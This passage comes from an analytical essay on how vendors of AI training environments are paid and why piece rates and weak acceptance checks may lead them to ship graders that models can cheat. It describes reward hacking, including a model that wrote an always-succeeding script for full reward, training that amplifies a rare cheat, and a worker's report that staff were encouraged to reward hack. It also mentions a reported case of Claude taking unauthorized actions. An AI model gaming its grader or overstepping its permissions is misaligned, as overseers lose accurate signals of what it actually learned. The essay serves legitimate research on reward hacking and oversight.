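A fixed order protects hardening only if the work goes to plan. Suppose the vendor has promised those 60 tasks by the end of the quarter and set aside 1,000 hours, enough for 10 hours of writing and 5 of hardening on each task it makes. Then the lab changes its instructions, and writing takes 12 hours per task. If the date and the number of tasks can't change, only 3 hours remain for hardening each one. A 20% overrun in writing, the visible work, has cut hardening, the hidden work, by 40%. If writing takes 15 hours, no time remains for hardening. In each case, the lab would still get 60 accepted tasks on the agreed date.

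A deadline can have this effect without a piece rate. A vendor on a fixed fee gains nothing from making more tasks, but it can still fall behind schedule. It can then ask for a later date, hire more people or make its staff work longer, but each of these costs money or annoys the customer, while skipping some of the hardening does neither at delivery.

Labs do change their instructions midway, according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report on data work for The Verge and New York magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. People across the industry told Dzieza that a lab takes a first batch, pauses to see how it affects the model, and comes back with a slightly different request. The vendor then finds that tasks take longer than it assumed in the cost estimate it gave the lab, so it cuts pay or tries to get people to work faster.

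Like builders' bonuses for finishing on time, a tight deadline should do less harm where the customer can check quality. It should therefore do less harm to a coding task, where software can check at least part of the grader, than to a legal task with a rubric that only a lawyer can judge.

A lab could check for the effect of deadline pressure by auditing its tasks months later and sorting them by delivery date. If deadlines leave the vendor too little time to harden tasks, the share that are hackable should be higher among tasks delivered just before a due date, and highest in orders where the instructions had changed. If the vendor doesn't know how to write good graders, the delivery date should make little difference.

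### From the vendor's contract to the contractor's pay

If a vendor is paid per accepted task, the simplest way to control its costs is to pay the contractors who write its graders per accepted task too.

Some job listings offer pay per accepted task. One on SimplyHired's Indian site offers a fixed $40 to $60 for each accepted command-line coding task, plus a performance bonus. It also lists the pay as 3,800 to 5,500 rupees per hour, roughly the same amount. This may mean that the employer expects a task to take about an hour, or only that the website's form required an hourly figure. Terac's *Experienced Software Engineers* listing offers $82 for creating and validating a coding task.

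Other firms, such as Surge AI, pay by the hour. Its *Senior Software Engineer* listing offers $100 to $150 or more per hour for building coding environments, and the job includes writing tests and trying to break model output. At $100 an hour, Terac's $82 per task would cover about 50 minutes of work, much less than the 90 minutes Auriel needs to read ten attempts. Surge AI and Terac may be hiring quite different people, but a contractor paid $82 per task has little reason to read many attempts.

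Mercor's *Technical Reviewer* listing offers $80 to $100 per hour for checking environments and their evaluation on behalf of a leading AI lab. Hourly pay for reviewers fits the theory, since nobody can easily count the flaws a reviewer should have found. The listing also suggests that at least one lab pays for some inspection separately from the tasks.

The best evidence of how pay connects the lab, the vendor and the contractor is *When you go from $2 million a month*, in which Mercor engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) describe how the company pays its contractors and bills its customers. When a contractor completes a task, a project lead records it in a spreadsheet and issues the bonus by hand, sometimes forgetting it or mistyping the amount. Mercor wants to replace this process with a single definition of "task complete" that every tool follows. A task that meets the definition would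 trigger both the payment to the contractor and the invoice to the customer. The company aims to automate 90% of its task-based payments this way.

This is a sensible way to fix a bookkeeping problem, but it would also pay the contractor and the vendor for the same measured output. Neither would earn anything for work that the definition of a complete task leaves out. The two engineers don't say what that definition is. If it requires a second person to have attacked the grader, the system would pay for hardening. If it requires only that the task runs and has a suitable pass rate, the contractor, like the vendor, would earn nothing for finding flaws that the lab doesn't check for.

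Hourly pay doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to work fast. Many of the workers Dzieza interviewed were paid by the hour at Mercor, but each task had a target time, and software tracked their work to the second. One worker saw colleagues mention in the group chat that they had gone over the target on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. As deadlines approached, managers threatened to remove people who worked too slowly. An hourly wage with a strict time limit is close to a piece rate, because a worker earns at most 3.5 hours' pay for a task with a 3.5-hour limit, however long it takes.

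One retail expert's job was to write requests that a model would fail. The target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. The expert switched off the tracking software, asked chatbots to help write the requests, and then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The vendor was selling human expertise, and the expert saved time on the part that was hard to check, as the theory would predict. But not everyone reacted this way. Another worker stopped the clock and kept working for free, so the pressure reduced that worker's pay and not necessarily the quality of the work.

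Most of these people wrote prompts and rubrics rather than coding environments, and those who agree to speak to a reporter may be unhappier than the rest. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job from project work. Reports from people who build environments are rarer. @SkyeSharkie, a former worker at a training-data provider, wrote that the firm discouraged people from marking environments as broken because doing so reduced volume.

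Salaried staff can face a weaker form of the same incentive. Mechanize tells applicants that it can measure productivity "relatively easily by looking at task output", and that people who quickly produce a lot of high-quality work tend to do well. Staff have a reason to make graders harder to exploit if managers inspect the graders when judging that output. But if managers mostly count tasks, promotion depends on the count, so even salaried staff have a reason to neglect work that managers don't see.

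A reward system can combine a measured count with judgment. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, gives contributors points toward authorship on its paper, but the project leads make the final decision and also consider contributions that the points don't capture. This works best in a group small enough for the leads to know who did careful work, which is hardly possible for a company with 30,000 contractors a week.

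### When the prediction fails

The prediction that vendors neglect hardening depends on three assumptions, each of which may be wrong for a particular vendor.

The first assumption is that hardening doesn't affect acceptance. In the example, hardening takes 50% more time per task, so it pays only if it raises the acceptance rate by more than half. That is impossible if the rate is already 90%. But if the lab rejected so many weak graders that only 50% of unhardened tasks passed, against 90% of hardened ones, the vendor would earn $60,000 with hardening and $50,000 without it. The founder who said revenue was limited by the "required quality" may be in roughly this position, though the quality that customers required may have been realism or difficulty instead.

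A lab could test whether a vendor hardens its graders to get tasks accepted by telling it that graders will be inspected more closely from a certain date. If so, the share of hackable tasks should then fall, mainly in the kinds of flaws the lab inspects for. But the vendor may neglect other aspects of its work. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that once a factory ensures the quality of its output, workers on piece rates may neglect the machines. Barber and Denain's interviewees also wanted tasks that vary in difficulty and build on common skills, which is hard to judge one task at a time. A vendor under close inspection might save time by making its tasks more alike.

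The second assumption is that the vendor doesn't care enough about quality for its own sake. Some founders are former researchers who would presumably be embarrassed to sell a grader that a model can cheat. In the example, avoiding that embarrassment has to be worth more than $30,000 per 1,000 hours, a third of the vendor's income, for the vendor to keep hardening its tasks under a piece rate. A vendor that cares less would still harden them if it were paid by the hour. Comparing one firm's work under both contracts is therefore more informative than comparing different firms. If its graders are equally good under both, including in projects where the customer never checks them, the firm probably cares about quality. If they are good only for customers who audit them or may place another order, the firm is protecting its future income.

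The third assumption is that hardening takes a lot of time. A model can attack a grader overnight, and the only cost is computing. At the $7.50 per attempt implied by Mechanize's $2,400 estimate, ten attempts cost less than an hour of an engineer's time at Surge's lowest rate. If such tools cut hardening from 5 hours to 15 minutes, the vendor in the example would lose only about $2,200, or 2.4% of its income. Computing would add about $7,300 if the model attacked each grader ten times. Hardening can also take little time per task when many tasks share a grader. One repair to the code that checks a simulated spreadsheet, for example, may protect hundreds of tasks.

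But AI also makes it faster to write tasks. Suppose it cuts the writing time from 10 hours to 2 and leaves hardening at 5. The vendor could then sell 450 unhardened tasks or about 129 hardened ones, so hardening would cost it 71% of its income instead of a third. The share lost depends on how long hardening takes compared with writing. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that vendors let AI write the software and barely check it. This suggests that, by early 2026, AI had sped up writing more than checking.

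Vendors' time records would show directly which of the two is falling faster. Without them, a lab could compare vendors on different kinds of contracts before and after a new tool for attacking graders becomes available. If the tool has cut hardening time to almost nothing, the share of hackable tasks should fall under all contracts, and the remaining flaws should mostly be ones the tool can't find. If the share falls only among vendors paid by the hour, hardening still takes enough time for the piece rate to matter.

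## How can a task pass the buyer's checks and still have a bad reward?

A piece rate does more harm when the buyer's acceptance check misses bad graders. No frontier lab has published its check, but public task collections, a task maker's guide and the interviews by Barber and Denain all suggest that labs use the same few automated tests, and a hackable task can pass them all.

### The usual checks

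Most of the buyer's checks are simple. The container has to build, and repeated runs have to give the same result. As in the SWE-rebench procedure, the grader must accept a reference solution, or *oracle*, and reject a *no-op*, an attempt that does nothing. The pass rate has to fall within a set range. A second model may also read the prompt and the grader and comment on their quality.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves untested | Least work that satisfies it |
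|---|---|---|---|
| Builds and runs repeatably | The lab can train on the task without crashes or random scores | Whether the score is right | A grader that makes the same mistake every time |
| Reference solution passes | At least one attempt can earn the reward | Other good solutions, and whether the reference does the job | Tests fitted to the reference's own output |
| Empty attempt fails | The reward requires some change | Everything between no work and the full solution | One test for any trace the reference leaves |
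| Pass rate in range | Today's model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails | How it succeeds and why it fails | Adding or removing hints, or loosening tests, until the rate fits |
| A model reviews the task | The prompt and grader look consistent to that model | How the grader scores real attempts | Running a similar model first and rewording what it flags |

Suppose the grader in the leap-year example checked only whether the file containing the calendar function had changed. It would accept the reference solution, reject the empty attempt and give the same result every time, but it would also give full reward to a model that just added a blank line to that file.

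Few vendors would sell anything so crude, but subtler graders can have the same gap. *Anchor* (2026) describes 300 tasks set in Odoo, a program companies use to manage purchases and stock. On every task, the reference solution earned full reward and the empty attempt earned none. The model can type a price into a purchase order in these tasks, so a grader that used the typed price would reward a model for entering a very low one. Anchor's grader calculates spending from the supplier's real prices and fails orders that depart from them. A grader without this protection would presumably have produced the same results on both checks, since the reference solution enters correct prices and the empty attempt buys nothing.

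Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write coding tasks, says the reference and no-op checks "determine whether our task is valid and solvable". The guide also asks for tests that fail cheating attempts and accept new but valid solutions, which neither check can confirm. When one of the checks fails, Abundant AI recommends running the task locally and giving the results to Claude Code or a similar coding agent to fix the problem. This probably saves a lot of time, but the agent can make the check pass either by repairing the grader or by fitting a test to whatever the reference produces, and the passing result looks the same in both cases.

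A stricter buyer can test attempts that fall between doing nothing and fully solving the task. Before relying on several benchmarks' graders, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested them by running truncated reference scripts and by corrupting single files in finished results. They also deleted individual tests from a grader to see whether any attempt's score would change. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) goes further and runs scripted cheats, all of which must score 0. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found 409 hackable tasks among 1,860 from public collections, which shows why such tests are needed.

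Model reviews can catch a test that contradicts the prompt, and Snorkel AI, which sells coding tasks, uses model-assisted checks alongside human experts. There is little evidence on how well such reviews judge a whole task. The nearest figures come from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of judging attempts at smartphone-assistant tasks. On 450 attempts that people had labeled by hand, a model judging alone had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the attempts it approved had failed. A grader that combined exact checks with narrower questions to a model reached 0.99. That grader ran on Llama 3.3, and current models are probably better judges. But reviewing a task is harder than judging an attempt, because the reviewer has to foresee attempts that nobody has made yet.

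### The OpenEnv proposal

OpenEnv, an open-source project that Meta and the AI platform Hugging Face launched in October 2025, offers a rare public example of a complete acceptance check. Its hub holds more than 4,000 environments, and users find it hard to tell which are good enough to train on. *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, by zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex, proposes testing submissions automatically. The proposal lists four conditions for a useful environment: it runs well at scale, a model can learn from it within hundreds of training steps, it is secure, and it isn't prone to reward hacking.

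The proposal then lists eleven tests. Ten concern the container and its paperwork. For example, two builds from the same source must be identical, the container must be able to start before its files have fully downloaded, and the metadata must state how much memory the task needs. The eleventh is a training run of about 500 steps, which must produce "signal" on a known model. None of the tests checks for reward hacking, although one of the four conditions concerns it.

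One of the ten does close a known loophole by barring the finished container from including the folder that stores the code's version history, where a model could look up the fix. The training run, however, could favor hackable tasks. If "signal" means a rising reward, a model that discovers a shortcut and repeats it will produce plenty of it, perhaps faster than a model learning a difficult skill.

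Two vendors, Mercor and Fleet AI, sit on the committee that governs OpenEnv, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and others, but there is little reason to blame them for the missing test. A program can compare two builds in seconds, while nobody has an equally simple test for reward hacking, so automatic checks tend to favor tests like build comparison. The proposal is also an early draft for a public hub, and labs that pay thousands of dollars per task may well check more.

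### How a shortcut meets the pass-rate rule

The rule of at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, is meant to remove tasks that the model never solves. If each attempt independently earns the reward with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of attempts that earn the reward | Chance of meeting the rule with 64 attempts | With 128 attempts |
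|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 27% | 47% |
| 1% | 47% | 72% |
| 3% | 86% | 98% |

Suppose that honest work can't solve a task, perhaps because its tests demand something impossible, but a shortcut earns the reward in 3% of attempts. The task meets the rule 86% of the time with 64 attempts and 98% of the time with 128. Without the loophole it would never meet the rule, so among tasks that honest work can't solve, the rule selects those with loopholes. It also rejects some good tasks more often than this flawed one. A sound but very hard task that the model solves honestly in 0.5% of attempts fails the 64-attempt rule 73% of the time.

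*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes one such task, which asked a model to study an old program for comparing software version numbers and write a replacement. The old program was broken and reported success for every comparison, even obviously false ones. The grader checked whether the replacement agreed with it. The model noticed the fault, wrote a script that always reported success, and got full reward. The grader would have marked a correct replacement as wrong, because it would have disagreed with the broken program on every false comparison.

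A founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero may be infeasible, unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. A single success appears to remove this doubt, so the vendor may skip the second person's attempt even when the only success came from a shortcut, which is when that attempt would be most useful.

Training then makes the problem worse. The original version of GRPO, a common training algorithm, takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average for that task and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it gets a weight of about +7.9 and each failure gets about −0.13. If that success was a cheat, the algorithm strongly reinforces the cheat and slightly discourages the 63 honest attempts. The pass rate then rises, as it would if the model were learning the skill. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping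 a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%, so a lab might drop this one in the mistaken belief that it had taught the skill.

Reading the successful attempts would often reveal the shortcut. At a 3% pass rate, about two of 64 attempts succeed, and reading both would take around 17 minutes at the pace Auriel W gives. But doing this for 50,000 tasks a month, the volume Foody mentioned for certain labs, would take about 14,400 hours, or the full-time work of some 90 people.

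### Difficulty from missing information

A vendor whose tasks are too easy has the opposite problem and needs to lower the pass rate. Making a task harder in a useful way, such as by adding steps that depend on each other, can take hours, while deleting a sentence from the prompt takes a moment and can lower the pass rate just as much. I know of no documented case of a vendor doing this deliberately, and a task writer who knows the intended answer can easily leave something out by accident.

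In *Task Fidelity Scaling Laws*, a talk for the data company Snorkel AI, Crawford (2026) named missing requirements as a common reason for rejecting tasks. An example accompanying the talk asks for a function that returns each name in a list once. The hidden test also requires the names to be in order of first appearance, so a function that returns them alphabetically fails even though it does what the prompt asked.

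If the model happens to preserve the original order in 30% of its attempts, the pass rate is 30% and the task looks moderately difficult. The reference solution passes because its author knew about the order, and the empty attempt fails. Training on such a task mostly teaches the model to guess an unstated preference. Terminal-Bench's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* therefore advises task authors to study failed attempts to find out whether the task is hard or its instructions and tests need repair.

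Crawford also reported an experiment on whether such flaws matter. Snorkel accepted tasks that were achievable, non-trivial and functionally correct and had a reliable environment, and rejected the rest. The accepted tasks had lower pass rates and took about twice as many tool calls. The company then trained the same model on each group, using equal numbers of tasks and equal amounts of computing. The rejected tasks improved it by about 1% and the accepted ones by about 6%. Crawford didn't name the model or the measure of improvement, and Snorkel sells carefully checked tasks, so the exact ratio means little. It is plausible that the accepted tasks helped more, though, which suggests that passing the simplest checks is a poor guide to a task's value in training.

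### Goodhart's law one level up

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. AI researchers usually illustrate this with reward hacking. The grader's score is a proxy for the intended work, and as training pushes the score up, it becomes a worse measure of that work.

The same thing can happen between the lab and the vendor. The lab uses its acceptance check to judge whether a grader is sound, but payment pushes vendors to pass the check, so passing becomes a worse guide to soundness. The two effects also add up, because a vendor that needs only to pass the check delivers a loose grader, and a model trained with that grader learns to exploit it. Meanwhile, the lab sees a high acceptance rate and a rising reward.

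The comparison has limits, because a training algorithm only reinforces whatever scored well, while people at a vendor usually know what the lab wants. Knowingly selling the lab a broken grader would be deceit, and they may refuse to do it on principle.

Labs can also write contracts with vendors and remember how earlier deals went. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) distinguished contracts that a court can enforce from *relational contracts*, informal agreements that hold because both firms want to keep their reputations. A court needs terms that an outsider can verify, but a relational contract can rest on things only the two firms see, such as when a lab researcher shows the vendor a model's attempt that plainly cheated. A lab can't use such an agreement to stop a model from cheating, because the model has no future orders to lose.

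A model also gets more trials than a vendor usually does. With 64 attempts in each of five passes, it tries one task 320 times, which is enough to find a rare loophole by chance. A vendor with a quarterly contract learns only a few times a year whether its customer was satisfied. But if the lab shares an automatic acceptance check for convenience, the vendor can run it on as many versions of a task as it likes before delivery, and could find loopholes by trial and error as the model does. This is one argument for keeping some checks secret.

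### Selection without any wish to cheat

The effect doesn't require a vendor to respond to the check. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) begins with a model in which a regulator admits everything that scores above a threshold. Selection alone can weaken the link between the score and the goal, even when nobody reacts to the rule.

In the earlier example, 1,000 hours produced 90 accepted tasks without hardening, 27 of them hackable, and 60 with hardening, 1.8 of them hackable. Suppose vendors that harden their tasks and vendors that don't each start with half of the total hours, and no vendor changes its practice. At the start, 19% of accepted tasks are hackable. If each vendor's share of the hours next quarter equals its share of income this quarter, the vendors that don't harden account for 60% of the hours after one quarter and about 84% after four,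 when 27% of accepted tasks are hackable.

Every founder in this example may believe in the product. Those who skip hardening have a customer that accepts 90% of their tasks and keeps ordering more, which they could reasonably take as praise. They can also charge less, since an accepted task takes them about 11 hours of work instead of 17.

The careful vendors would get more orders if labs bought according to how much each vendor's tasks improved a model. Some buyers try to do this, and a gap as large as the one Snorkel reported would be hard to miss. But a lab that mixes many vendors' tasks in one training run can't easily tell whose tasks helped, whereas it can see the acceptance rate the same day.

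Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four types of Goodhart effect, which can all occur in this trade:

- *Regressional*: a measure contains noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. If luck and real quality vary equally among vendors, with normal distributions, a vendor that looks 10 points better than average is on average only 5 points better.
- *Extremal*: the measure works in the ordinary range but not at its edges. A pass rate of 30% may usually indicate a reasonable task, while at 2% a larger share of the successes could be accidents or cheats.
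- *Causal*: someone acts on the measure and breaks its connection with the goal. A lab that adds hints to a broken task until the pass rate looks right has changed the number without repairing the grader.
- *Adversarial*: another party with different goals causes the breakdown, for example a vendor that wants payment more than soundness.

The adversarial type includes the *cobra effect*, named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A vendor that removes information from prompts to lower the pass rate would be doing something similar. Manheim and Garrabrant also described a version in which the agent tampers with nothing and only applies more selection. For example, a vendor could have a model write 1,000 draft tasks and submit the ones that pass the check. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial"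 is too broad to be a useful category. The objection has some force in this trade, because the label would cover both a fraudulent vendor and one that merely filters its drafts.

The damage from such selection depends on how large the errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They proved that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of differences between measure and goal. The strong form is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that rare errors can be very large. Graders may well have such a tail, since most flaws lower a model's score by a few points while a few give full reward for no work.

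### How closely the measure matches the goal

Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that in their model, a performance measure can respond to activities the employer doesn't want, such as manipulating accounting figures. They also mentioned a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. A vendor can similarly adjust a task to suit the buyer's check, which is a separate activity from writing tasks and hardening them.

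The economist George Baker published a model of this mismatch in 1992. In it, the agent works too hard when effort mainly raises the measure and too little when it mainly serves the principal, so the best contract has weaker incentives than the standard theory would recommend. In 2002 Baker expressed the mismatch as the angle between two vectors, and Gibbons gives a simple version.

Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the vendor's effort on visible work, hardening and dressing tasks up for the check. The vector f lists what one more unit of each is worth to the lab, and g lists how much it raises the measured result. Pay is s + bp, where s is a fixed fee, p the measured result and b the pay rate. If each activity costs ½a² and nobody minds risk, the vendor chooses aᵢ = b·gᵢ, so it works on whatever moves the measure. The joint surplus is then

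b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g),

where f·g is the sum of the products f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + f₃g₃. The rate that maximizes it is

b = (f·g)/(g·g) = (|f|/|g|) cos θ.

Here |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two arrows and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths only corrects for the scale of the measure. The cosine shows alignment. It is 1 when the measure rewards each activity in proportion to its value and 0 when it rewards only useless ones. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, showed that the squared cosine is the share of the best possible surplus that a contract based on this measure can achieve.

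The following table sets f to (10, 8, 0), so that dressing tasks up has no value to the lab.

| What raises the measured result | g | cos θ | Best rate b | Share of best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible work only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.78 | 10 | 61% |
| Visible work and dressing up | (1, 0, 1) | 0.55 | 5 | 30% |
| Visible work and, half as strongly, hardening | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.98 | 11.2 | 96% |
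| All three | (1, 0.5, 1) | 0.73 | 6.2 | 53% |

When the vendor can satisfy a check by dressing tasks up, the best pay rate and the resulting surplus are both half what they would be if it couldn't. A check that responds even partly to hardening does much better. A real check would probably resemble the fourth row rather than the third, which looks almost ideal, because the vendor can target any test of hardening it knows about.

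These numbers assume that the activities don't compete for the vendor's time. Budde showed that when activities interact, the achievable share depends on the angle between the effort the contract produces and the ideal effort. In an example with complementary activities, the interaction raised the share from one half to three quarters. For a vendor, it lowers the share. If visible work and hardening are substitutes, with the cost interaction C₁₂ set at 0.5 and effort counted as a change from the vendor's usual level, the share in the first row falls from 61% to 43%.

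Baker also used the model to show that a performance measure can correlate strongly with the goal and still be a bad basis for pay. Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and its company's share price. Both may rise and fall with the economy, but paying managers for earnings leads them to neglect the long term. A lab might likewise find that tasks with reliable containers and good paperwork tend to have sound graders, because careful vendors do all three well. If the lab then pays for containers and paperwork, vendors can earn more by improving those two without improving the graders.

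## What do people in the trade say about vendors' incentives?

Some of the people who build, buy and review environments have spoken publicly about the trade. Many complain about quality, and a few blame the way labs buy. Most also have something to sell, and complaints about other vendors help them sell it.

### One worker's account

In August 2026, @SkyeSharkie, who had just lost a job at an AI training data supplier, described the work there on X without naming the firm. The firm made automatically graded tasks in which models use ordinary software or call tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other programs. @SkyeSharkie said that nearly all of its environments were rushed, poor imitations of the real products, written by AI with little checking.

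The firm discouraged bug reports because they reduced volume. It wanted staff to find the parts of an environment that still worked and build tasks around those. It also encouraged task designers, and the models that produced example solutions, to work around the faults until they got the automatic confirmation of success. The worker said "they were *encouraged* to reward hack".

Working around a fault to get the confirmation is probably riskier than setting a task in a part of the buggy program that works. A task of the second kind can still have a sound grader. But suppose the save button in a copied sales program does nothing, and reloading the page triggers the confirmation. A reference solution that reloads the page passes, so the task meets the usual acceptance check, but a model that clicks "save", as a real user would, gets no reward.

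The worker also said that the firm was inconsistent in replacing real product names with placeholders. A model that came across a real name therefore couldn't conclude that it had left the simulation. Neither a count of tasks nor a pass rate would reveal this inconsistency.

The account is specific, but it covers one firm, and nobody can check it without the firm's name. The worker also doesn't say how the customer paid or what the customer inspected at delivery, so the account is evidence of pressure for volume, which a quota or a deadline could produce as easily as a piece rate. The worker believes this pressure is standard in the industry, partly because an earlier job making synthetic 3D data, going back to 2023, was the same, but two jobs are a small sample. The worker had just been laid off and may be angry, although a person who wanted revenge would probably have named the employer.

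### The reported pause in purchases

In later posts, the same worker put part of the blame on the labs, saying their orders push vendors toward these faults. Some vendor executives had contacted the worker and seemed to want to fix the faults. The worker also cited other, unnamed people in the industry who said Anthropic had recently paused purchases of training data from vendors.

The claim that Anthropic paused its data purchases is hearsay, and the reason for the pause is even less certain. When someone asked whether Anthropic needed less data or had finally looked at what it was buying, the worker was sure it was the latter. The worker relied on two separate reports, one that purchases had stopped and another that Anthropic was enlarging the team that manages the quality of outsourced data. Together they make a concern about quality plausible, but they don't establish why the purchases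 stopped.

Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the claim in its public statements from that time. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, but didn't mention purchases from vendors. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said it paused them to gain time to introduce real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. A lab that has paused part of its training needs fewer new tasks for a while, so it might stop buying even from vendors it was happy with.

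The worker's point about labs' orders has some indirect support. Anthropic admitted that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It didn't distinguish between environments its staff built and those it bought from vendors. If the backlog included bought environments, vendors had less reason to expect anyone to find a weak grader.

### Complaints from buyers and reviewers

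Auriel W, the researcher who worked on Gemini, has seen far more vendors' products than a worker at one firm could. She describes environments that produce random errors or stop working under light use. In one of her examples, a copy of a sales program returns customer records that are several minutes out of date when it is busy. The model acts sensibly on the old record, gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, the grader rewards a customer-support model for changing a ticket from "open" to "resolved", so the model learns to click "resolve" even when the customer still has the problem.

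Auriel mostly blames the poor quality of the products she describes on a lack of skill. She argues that many machine learning researchers learned algorithms and mathematics but never how to build reliable software, and she advises them to learn from the engineers who run their company's production systems. She doesn't discuss how labs pay vendors. But she saw finished products and couldn't necessarily tell whether the people who made them were unskilled or in a hurry. She also says on her blog that she has sat through more data pitches than she cares to count, and pitches include products that no lab buys. The products labs pay for may therefore be better than the ones she describes.

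The lab researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about buggy copies of websites also blamed the way vendors work for the existence of many useless environments. A neolab researcher was more concerned about supervision, because paid contractors still need someone to motivate them, make sure they aren't just using a language model, and check that the work is really verified. The researcher called this "the grunt work" and said that people willing to oversee it are hard to find. A founder said that maintaining quality during growth is the main bottleneck, and found it easier to recruit experts than to manage them.

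These remarks fit the theory's picture of a job whose quality is hard to observe, but none of those interviewees said that the contract rewards the wrong thing. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) come closer to saying so in *Terminal Wrench*, a study of public coding tasks with graders that models can cheat. They write that as the market grows, so does "the pressure to ship tasks quickly", often before anyone has tried hard to break the grader. They had reviewed tasks for a public benchmark, so they knew how graders fail. But they offer no evidence for this remark, which appears in their introduction, and their experiments covered public tasks, not what vendors deliver to labs.

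Sean Cai, who writes about the data market and privately tests vendors' tasks, is harsher. In a talk published as AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), Cai said that labs insist on using 20 to 30 vendors because they don't trust any of them to maintain quality as volume grows. Kourabi and Patel said that Anthropic uses many vendors to keep prices down. Both explanations could be true. A lab with many suppliers can drop a bad one more easily, though it has more trouble identifying which one that is.

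Cai also described a sales method he called "Goodhart's law with a profit motive". A vendor has experts write plausible tasks, keeps the ones a model gets wrong, and presents them as a difficult benchmark. It then sells data to the lab for improving its score on that benchmark. The vendor thus controls both the product and the benchmark that is supposed to be used to judge it. Cai gave no figures on how common this is. He ended the talk by announcing his own business, which will help companies sell data from their real work, and that data will compete directly with the invented tasks he had criticized.

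### What vendors say about quality

Vendors often agree that much of the trade's output is poor. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told Lenny's Podcast (2025) that people in the business don't understand what quality means and think they can get it by adding workers. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* warns labs against scaling their models without improving their training environments. Invisible Technologies' *The grader problem* argues that when training goes wrong, the grader is at fault, not the training algorithm. Chakra Labs lists "hard to hack" among its requirements for a good task and adds, "We obsess over task design".

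These statements show that vendors know what a good grader requires, so ignorance can't explain much of the problem. They don't show that the firms' own graders are good, because a vendor that hadn't hardened its graders could easily publish the same statements and would have every reason to.

The interviews by Barber and Denain are somewhat better evidence because the speakers were anonymous and had less to gain. People at startups and labs consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important part of quality. But the researcher who called it "the minimum" worked for a neolab, and neolabs, as buyers, want robust graders. The founders quoted spoke more about how hard such graders are to provide.

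Foody gave the most detailed first-hand explanation of that difficulty. In the Sequoia Capital talk, he defined quality as realism plus accurate graders. To write a grader for a slide deck, an expert has to anticipate perhaps ten different good decks and dozens of possible mistakes. He said the model being trained can't write the grader reliably, because it might get half the criteria for its own mistakes wrong, which is too much noise to train on. Mercor sells the work of human experts, so this is also a sales argument. But it is consistent with what Barber and Denain's founder said about needing many iterations, and Foody had little reason to exaggerate how often his own product could go wrong.

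### Can a bounty produce more care?

AI Engineer's *Datacurve* profiles a vendor that has multimillion-dollar lab contracts and gets its coding data from outside engineers through paid challenges. Its founder, Serena Ge, defended this kind of pay in an October 2025 interview, arguing that long-term contracts lead to low-effort work by people who coast at $200 an hour, according to TBPN Digest's *DataCurve's 18-year-old founder raises $15M Series A* (2025). Sacra's *Bounty-Based Coding for Correctness*, a note for investors, similarly argues that engineers take more time over unusual cases because they earn nothing until their work passes automated tests and a human review.

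This is compatible with multitask theory, though it may look like the opposite of what the theory predicts. Ge's complaint about hourly pay describes ordinary moral hazard, which a bounty should reduce. Whether a bounty also leads to better graders depends on whether anyone tries to cheat the grader before approving the work, as with Mercor's definition of a complete task.

In one advertisement, Datacurve promised $80 to $100 per accepted Python challenge, with bonuses for "high-volume or standout work", which rewarded both quantity and quality. At the $200 an hour that Ge mentioned, $100 would pay for half an hour, though the offer was also open to people who earn much less. In another advertisement, Datacurve offered $40 to $1,500 per project, depending on its complexity and quality. This comes closer to paying for quality itself, if someone at the company can judge it.

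Datacurve also says it maintains its quality standards by admitting only top engineers, who compete for prizes of up to $1,000. Ge has said that money isn't their main motive, according to *Datacurve raises $15 million to take on Scale AI*. If she is right, they may do some careful work without extra pay, as the theory requires for hidden quality to survive. But Ge was promoting a company that had just raised $15 million. Neither she nor Sacra gives figures comparing faults in bounty work with those in hourly work.

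### Incentives, skill or difficulty

A buyer who receives a bad grader can't tell from the grader alone why it is bad. The vendor may have neglected it because it earned nothing by improving it, may not have known how to write a better one, or may have worked carefully and still missed a loophole. These explanations lead to similar complaints but differ in other ways:

| Explanation | Does the vendor know about the faults? | Where are the faults? | What would help? |
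|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted incentives | Often, or it avoids finding out | Mainly in what the buyer doesn't check | Different pay or closer inspection |
| Lack of skill | Seldom | Everywhere, including in plain view | Better engineers and training |
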